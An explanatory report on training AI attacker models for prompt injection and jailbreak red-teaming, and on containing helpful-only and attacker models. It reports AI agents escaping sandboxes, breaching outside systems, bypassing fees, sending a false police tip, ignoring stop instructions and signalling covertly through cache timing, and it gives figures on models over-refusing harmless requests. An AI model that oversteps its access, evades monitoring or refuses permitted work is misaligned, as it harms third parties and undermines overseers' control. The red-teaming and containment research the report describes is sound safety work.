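GPT-5.6 had an advantage over GPT-Red in these tests. OpenAI had used GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 could learn the patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could still test and revise its attacks during the competition-style evaluation, but this helps less than further training would.

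A low failure rate against GPT-Red may therefore mean that GPT-5.6 is hard to attack in general, or only that it has learned to resist GPT-Red. A better test would be to resume GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the target, or to use a strong attacker that someone else trained separately.

OpenAI tried to make some of its tests unfamiliar to GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back from training several collections of tasks and all agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. On these tests, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 11% to just under 50%, even though GPT-5.6 had trained on other attacks from GPT-Red. OpenAI chose some of the attacks for their strength, so ordinary attacks should succeed less often.

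GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks in the competition's dataset, after OpenAI corrected one grading mistake. But people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and had no chance to revise them when they failed against it.

### Whether the results extend to jailbreaks

These results are about prompt injection and don't show that GPT-Red is equally good at jailbreaks. Its training included some jailbreak tasks, in which it tried to steer a conversation towards help the target should refuse to give. A judge scored how close the target's reply came to the most harmful possible answer. OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the prohibited material and only asked for something like a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. It also rejected attacks that weren't plausible as conversations.

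But GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and OpenAI lists jailbreaks among the areas it still wants to cover better. Jailbreaks may also be harder to learn from, because a judge model usually has to score them. If the judge accepts convincing but fake harmful answers, as the eight judges tested in *Strategic Dishonesty* did, reinforcement learning will reward the attacker for obtaining them.

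Most of the evidence on training attackers for jailbreaks comes from experiments with small open models. The experiments differ in whether the same model serves as both attacker and defender.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers it as the defender, without access to the reasoning it wrote as the attacker. Half of the 26,000 original requests are harmful and half are harmless. The guard model WildGuard judges the results. The attacker is rewarded when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender receives the opposite reward.

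The harmless requests keep the defender from winning by refusing everything. A further reward for preserving the original request's intent discourages the attacker from turning a harmless request into a harmful one.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, every answer is safe at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve its result by changing only its own strategy. An unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, and any safe answer, including a plain refusal, scores at least 0. The attacker tries to minimise this score. If some prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could use it every time and keep the defender's score at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two sides would not be at an equilibrium.

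The proof doesn't require the two sides to share a model, and "safe" only means safe according to the judge. Actual training ends far from an equilibrium. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the success rate fell from 86.4% to 48.9% against Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.5% to 21.4% against Llama-3.1-8B. Both models answered slightly more of XSTest's safe questions than before.

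Training the attacker and defender together improved both. On the same collection, attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against a larger Qwen model trained this way, compared with 50.5% when the model had trained on fixed attacks. No tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks, while an attacker trained against an unchanging defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. OpenAI saw similar repetition when it trained an attacker against only one defender.

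Self-RedTeam trains on single messages, and its defence was less effective against attacks that span several turns. A separate system that attacks this way still achieved 66% of its goals against the larger Qwen model, down from 76%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also use one model for both roles. A judge scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), and the rewards always add up to 1:

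*attacker's reward = (score − 1) ÷ 4*

*defender's reward = (5 − score) ÷ 4*

The program also saves goals at which the attacker failed and attacks that the defender failed to resist, so that the model can practise on them again. It chooses among them using:

*priority = (1 − latest reward) + c × √(ln N ÷ (n + 1))*

Here *N* is the number of saved cases, *n* is how many times the model has replayed this one, and *c* sets how strongly the program favours rarely replayed cases. The model therefore practises mostly on cases it still handles badly or has rarely replayed.

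The reported improvements are much larger than Self-RedTeam's. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of PAIR, an automated attacker that rewrites its prompt after each failure, fell from 80.4% to 2.4%. But all 5,000 training goals were harmful, and a defender that refused everything would get the maximum reward. The trained model refused 25.3% of the safe requests in a false-refusal test, fewer than any of the four other defences tested. Wang and colleagues give no figure for the original model, so it is unclear how much the training changed this rate. The model's score on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 79.5 to 72.6.

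### Separate attacker and defender models

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender that share no parameters. They argue that rewarding the attacker for every failure by the defender makes the attacker's job too easy, since it can win by getting the defender to write gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead has to disguise whether a request is harmful. It wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The judge picks the better of two results, which they consider more reliable than scoring each separately.

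They compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on two models. The attack columns show success rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks from HarmBench, a standard test, and for PAIR. The last column shows how many harmless requests the model answered when they resembled jailbreaks:

| Model | Training | Fixed jailbreaks | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 31.6% | 45.0% | 100.0% |
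| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 37.2% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 4.7% | 7.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 25.0% | 42.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 23.7% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvGame | 7.4% | 9.1% | 69.9% |

AdvGame gave the strongest defence, but the Llama model trained with it refused three in ten of the harmless requests. The comparison of these refusals may be unfair to Self-RedTeam, because Paulus and colleagues trained the Self-RedTeam version of Llama themselves from public code. Liu and colleagues report that their own version answered 93.6% of such requests.

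Using separate models explains only part of AdvGame's advantage. Paulus and colleagues also tested a version closer to Self-RedTeam, which used separate models but had a judge score each answer individually. Fixed jailbreaks succeeded against this version's Qwen defender 14.9% of the time, close to Self-RedTeam's 16.8%. The difference was larger on WildJailbreak, at 22.3% against 41.1%, but this version also used AdvGame's rewards, which differ from Self-RedTeam's. Much of the remaining improvement seems to come from using a judge that compares answers and a technique that stabilizes training.

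The effect of training the attacker to attack better depended on the test. When Paulus and colleagues taught it only the required format, success on the fixed jailbreaks barely changed (5.1% against 4.7%), but success on WildJailbreak roughly doubled, from 8.5% to 16.6%.

AdvGame also illustrates the problem with testing a model only against the attacker it trained with. With ten tries per goal, the trained attacker succeeded on 55.6% of goals against the original Qwen model but only 11.3% against the defender it trained with. A very different attack, which uses the target's internals to find strings of unreadable text, succeeded on 25.3% of goals against the same defender. AdvGame deliberately used only readable attacks in training, so a developer who tested only with the trained attacker would have underestimated the risk by more than half.

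Wang and colleagues report the opposite result on sharing. PAIR succeeded against their Qwen defender 6.9% of the time without a shared model and 2.4% of the time with one. But their training never penalised false refusals, so the lower rate may only mean that the shared model refused more often. Neither experiment shows which design defends better.

### What happens to the model's own refusals

In the shared designs, rewarding a model for attacking didn't weaken its refusals, because the model also earned rewards for refusing harmful requests as the defender. In the clearest case, an uncensored Llama model refused 84.6% of the toxic requests in one test after Self-RedTeam training, up from 1.4%. It also became more cautious with harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, answering 80.6% of them, down from 99.2%.

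Refusals can also spread to the attacking role. In one of eight models that Liu and colleagues trained, the attacker occasionally declined to rewrite requests, including a harmless question about Cambodian history. They suggest that sharing parameters between the roles may be the cause. These refusals could make the model safer to release, but they also make it a less useful attacker and leave the defender with fewer hard attacks to learn from.

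Usually, though, the shared model learns to behave differently in each role, so stronger refusals don't remove its skill at attacking. Wang and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 84.5% of goals against Qwen3-8B and 59% against GPT-4o. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is necessarily unsafe as a defender. That is too strong as a general rule, since the ordinary reasoning models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested could also attack when told to. But a company that releases a shared model is releasing one trained to attack, and someone may find instructions that bring out that skill.

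With separate models, the defender is never rewarded for attacking, so nothing in the training discourages it from refusing. This is a good reason to prefer separate models when the defender will be released, even if a shared model turns out to defend just as well. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys. The attacker must be willing to attack, however. Paulus and colleagues could use an ordinary Qwen model as the attacker, but the safety-tuned Llama refused, so they replaced it with an uncensored version.

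## Keeping helpful-only models and attackers away from users

A developer that trains an attacker, or uses a helpful-only model to write examples for a classifier, has a model it doesn't want the public to use. Deleting the model after each project would be safest, but developers also need such models to measure what their products could do without refusals.

### What can go wrong

A thief who copied a helpful-only model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model on private computers where no classifier checks the requests. The thief could get much of the same benefit from a stolen chat model by fine-tuning it to stop refusing, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their attackers. A dedicated attacker model would be more valuable to steal, because few thieves could afford to repeat a training run as large as GPT-Red's.

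Guarding the weights does little to prevent misuse by employees who have permission to use the model. One of them could ask a helpful-only model for something the public version would refuse, and would probably get it.

A released model could also learn an attacker's behaviour if the two share parameters, as in Self-RedTeam, or if the developer trains the released model to imitate the attacker's messages. The risk is lower with OpenAI's use of GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 received the attacks as text to resist.

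Unsafe actions during tests are the best-documented danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment during a hacking evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

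A released model has two layers of protection: the refusals it learned in training, and the classifiers and monitoring that the company places around it. These models ran without the usual safeguards, but that does not by itself make them helpful-only. Anthropic states that its models had their safety training and were not helpful-only versions. OpenAI describes its models as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", which suggests a narrower change than removing all training to avoid harm.

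| Model | Trained refusals | Classifiers and monitoring used for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary released model | In place | In place |
| Claude models in the three cases | In place | Absent |
| OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face | Reduced for hacking tasks | Absent |
| Helpful-only model | Absent | Depends on the test |

### Why developers test models without refusals

A capability test that counts refusals as failures can underestimate a model's ability. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 70 of the 100, regardless of difficulty. It would solve about 18 of the remaining 30 and score about 18%. The 60% figure matters more for safety, because a jailbreak, or fine-tuning by someone who stole the model, might remove the refusals.

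A model that refuses most hacking requests can still be good at hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95%. Yet Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can turn a browser flaw into a full attack.

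Tests on a helpful-only model can also give too low a score, because training a model to stop refusing can weaken its other abilities and may leave a few refusals. Testing several versions helps. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its evaluations on multiple helpful-only snapshots, multiple snapshots with ordinary safety training, and the final release candidate. A cautious developer would use the highest score from any version.

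Outside experts have also used helpful-only models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tested their own biological scenarios on one during the assessments of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They rated how much its guidance would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. Testing the public version might have shown them mainly what it refuses.

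Government testers use helpful-only models to check safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute received helpful-only variants while it searched for universal jailbreaks against the company's biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving such variants to the same institute and to its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the variants made the scoring of harmful outputs more precise. For example, a tester can compare a jailbroken answer with the helpful-only model's answer to the same question to see how much of the dangerous detail the jailbreak obtained.

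### Controls on copies and staff

The simplest control is to keep the weights of helpful-only and attacker models separate from those of deployed models. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, which it describes as internal-only, so that hostile users can't get at the skills the model learned. The post on *GPT-Red* doesn't cover where the weights are stored, which employees can use them or whether anyone logs that use.

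The Hugging Face breach shows that restricting a model to internal use doesn't necessarily keep it off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never intended to release and that only a few employees used.

Finding every copy can also be hard. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models and locking down the weights. Six days later, the company found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version from the same family. It has since moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

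Some developers also require staff to apply for access to helpful-only models. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published companies' answers to questions about their internal safeguards. Two companies, neither of them OpenAI, reported that they grant access only to applicants with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. Without a time limit, people would keep their access after moving to other projects. The survey listed these controls as a single option, so the answers don't show who approves the requests, how long access lasts or how many people have it.

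OpenAI instead referred to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its rules for managing severe risks. It believed that models at or near the framework's "Critical" level would need extra controls during development, and it had no models at that level. That answer is now out of date. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities. It applied its strictest controls to Astra and other hacking-related work, and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that last until withdrawn. These measures cover research systems in general, so they don't show whether employees must apply to use a helpful-only model.

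Only one company in the survey reported logging all internal inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence of some of the incidents that followed. Anthropic found its first three cases in late July 2026, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which happened in January and came to light in August.

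Someone also has to review the logs. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, but the AI agent it relied on missed the set containing the fourth case. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This review found no other cases as serious. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress again asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic's reply to their first letter hadn't addressed the question.

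No company in the 2025 survey reported analysing all internal use for abnormal activity. OpenAI has since moved closer to this, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring that covers most settings, including every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. But a helpful-only model can write something dangerous for an employee without using tools, so such misuse could still escape notice.

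### Restricted networks and outside testers

A restricted network should contain the model even if it tries to get out. OpenAI now trains its frontier models in sandboxes that limit what they can do, on virtual machines that separate their work from the underlying computer. A perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

Anthropic's evaluations in the July cases ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic but not the organisations that Claude reached over the internet. Anthropic has since added a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that monitors for attempts to probe or escape from a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

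Outside testers usually get less access than staff. By default, OpenAI gives them models it intends to release, and provides helpful-only models only when an evaluation requires them. Its contracts treat unreleased models and their outputs as confidential. OpenAI mentions strict security measures for this kind of access but doesn't specify them. Anthropic gave the two government institutes model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, but its account doesn't cover where these models ran or when the access ended.

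Containment also depends on every tester with deeper access. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, the security company Irregular, and neither company knew about the open connection. The UK institute has also reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

OpenAI's contracts require testers to get the company's approval before they publish, even when they have found a weakness in its containment. This could make such failures harder for the public to learn about. OpenAI says it reviews testers' work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several critical evaluators have published under these terms.

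### Two tests of containment in autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes models that took actions on real websites that nobody had intended. The incidents are less serious than the earlier break-ins, but they happened in a wider range of work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples:

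- Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run commands and finish the calculation.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times, although its instructions were to stop before the final submission.
- In another run, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide.
- Claude Mythos 5, while an Anthropic researcher was using it, got around a fee for a state agency's data.

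Neither The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* nor Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* describes any of the models as helpful-only or as an attacker. The models probably had their safety training, but neither article confirms this.

These cases show that instructions are an unreliable way to contain a model. Haiku 4.5 expected another confirmation page, so it sent a form it had been trying not to send. The instructions in the police case ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but whoever wrote them hadn't thought to rule out submitting forms. A network block doesn't depend on anyone anticipating each harmful action, or on the model understanding the page.

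Detection was also slow. Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. In a test, its new tools for detecting and blocking such actions stopped all the reported cases, but the company already knew what those cases looked like.

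OpenAI's November account describes a more direct test, because a model escaped from a network that OpenAI had tightened after the Hugging Face breach. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the account, dates the escape to 20 September. The model, a research model in training, exploited a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that matches web names to addresses, and gained limited internet access. It reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

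None of the press reports on this escape identifies the model as helpful-only or as an attacker. OpenAI relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain then, and that reasoning applies to any model being trained.

The sandbox failed in September, but the monitoring worked much better than in July. It flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the Hugging Face case, agents reached the internet on 8 July, but OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity that led to its investigation until 19 July.

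One earlier alert, on 27 June, led OpenAI's responders to agents that were misusing an internal service in the same hacking evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. Faster alerts wouldn't have helped with that decision. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Once they order a halt, a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds.

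OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September escape is better evidence because OpenAI had not seen that escape when it built the system.

OpenAI found it difficult to cut its training environments off from the internet completely. After July, it kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the environments, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that gave them limited internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the agents escaped from virtual machines and found a way to pass messages to each other by timing how long a processor's cache took to load. OpenAI fixed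 or restricted these routes and resumed training on 1 October, using a stored copy of web material instead of live websites.

A willing attacker is therefore useful for testing containment as well as chatbots. The results also suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on a sandbox to contain a helpful-only model until capable attackers have tried to escape from it.

### Vetted access for defenders

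OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives some customers access to models with fewer refusals for computer-security work. The Daybreak Blue tier is meant for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for work such as penetration testing, in which security staff break into a system with its owner's permission.

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals of advanced hacking requests came from its training, not from the guardrails around it. It answered 1.5% of OpenAI's advanced hacking requests with standard safeguards and only 2.0% with Blue access, which removes those outer guardrails. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model, answered 57.3%, and security researchers complained that it kept refusing. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%, but this measures how often the model responds, not how good its answers are.

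OpenAI verifies the identity of Daybreak customers before they send any requests. It requires legal attestations, restricts what customers may use the models for and monitors them. Individual users also need a physical security key. This should work better than having users claim authorisation in the prompt, because the model doesn't have to judge an unsupported claim. Such claims didn't help the students in the study by Campbell and colleagues.

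The conditions have become stricter as the models have improved. According to OpenAI's help page for the programme, Blue customers get reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra, which require Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval, and the API accepts requests for it only from approved network addresses. Reduced refusals are off by default in the newer tools. Customers may not resell their access or build it into products for other people.

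This is a much smaller exception than handing out a helpful-only model. OpenAI keeps the weights and can withdraw access, and the reduced refusals apply only to computer security. Approved users could still abuse the models, and the models could still act unsafely, so OpenAI advises customers to run them in sandboxes without access to sensitive systems or the open internet. OpenAI gives no figures in the announcement or the help page for how many applicants it approves or how much misuse it finds.

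Daybreak may not help the testers who most need a model that will write attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and the help page defines the permitted work in terms of computer security, so a researcher who wants to write jailbreaks for a chatbot might not qualify.

### Why open weights are different

All of these controls depend on the developer holding the only copies of the model's weights. Once the developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without logs or identity checks and fine-tune it to stop refusing. If someone later finds a dangerous use, the developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

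Before releasing the model, the developer therefore has to find out what it could do without refusals. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, its open model, by fine-tuning it as a malicious user might and measuring whether it could reach the "High" level of biological or hacking capability in the company's framework. Few outside groups have the computing power and expertise to repeat these experiments, so OpenAI asked external assessors to review its methods and results instead. Their comments led to changes in the final procedure.

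Such a test gives a rough upper limit on what the fine-tuning methods available at the time can get out of a model's weights. Later methods might get more, so a developer should leave a margin between the test result and the level it considers dangerous. A developer has even less reason to publish a dedicated attacker, because people could misuse it without fine-tuning it first.

### Questions to ask a developer

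A customer, auditor or regulator can use these questions to judge a developer's arrangements:

1. **Copies:** Can the developer list every copy and checkpoint of its helpful-only and attacker models, and everyone who can use each one?
2. **Approval:** Does someone outside the project approve each request for access, and does access end automatically on a set date?
3. **Logs:** Do the logs cover plain conversations as well as tool use? The developer should keep them for at least a year, since one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months.
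4. **Authority to stop:** Who reads the alerts, and can that person halt a run without first proving that something is wrong?
5. **Network:** Does the software block outside connections, or do the instructions merely tell the model not to use them? Have capable attackers tried to get out recently?
6. **Outside testers:** Do their systems meet the same standard, and may they publish what went wrong?
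7. **Leakage:** Did the released model share parameters with an attacker, or learn to imitate one? If so, the developer should check whether it attacks more effectively than a comparable model without that training.
8. **Past failures:** How did the developer learn of its previous incidents, and how long did it take? A developer that reports none should be able to show that it has searched its logs.
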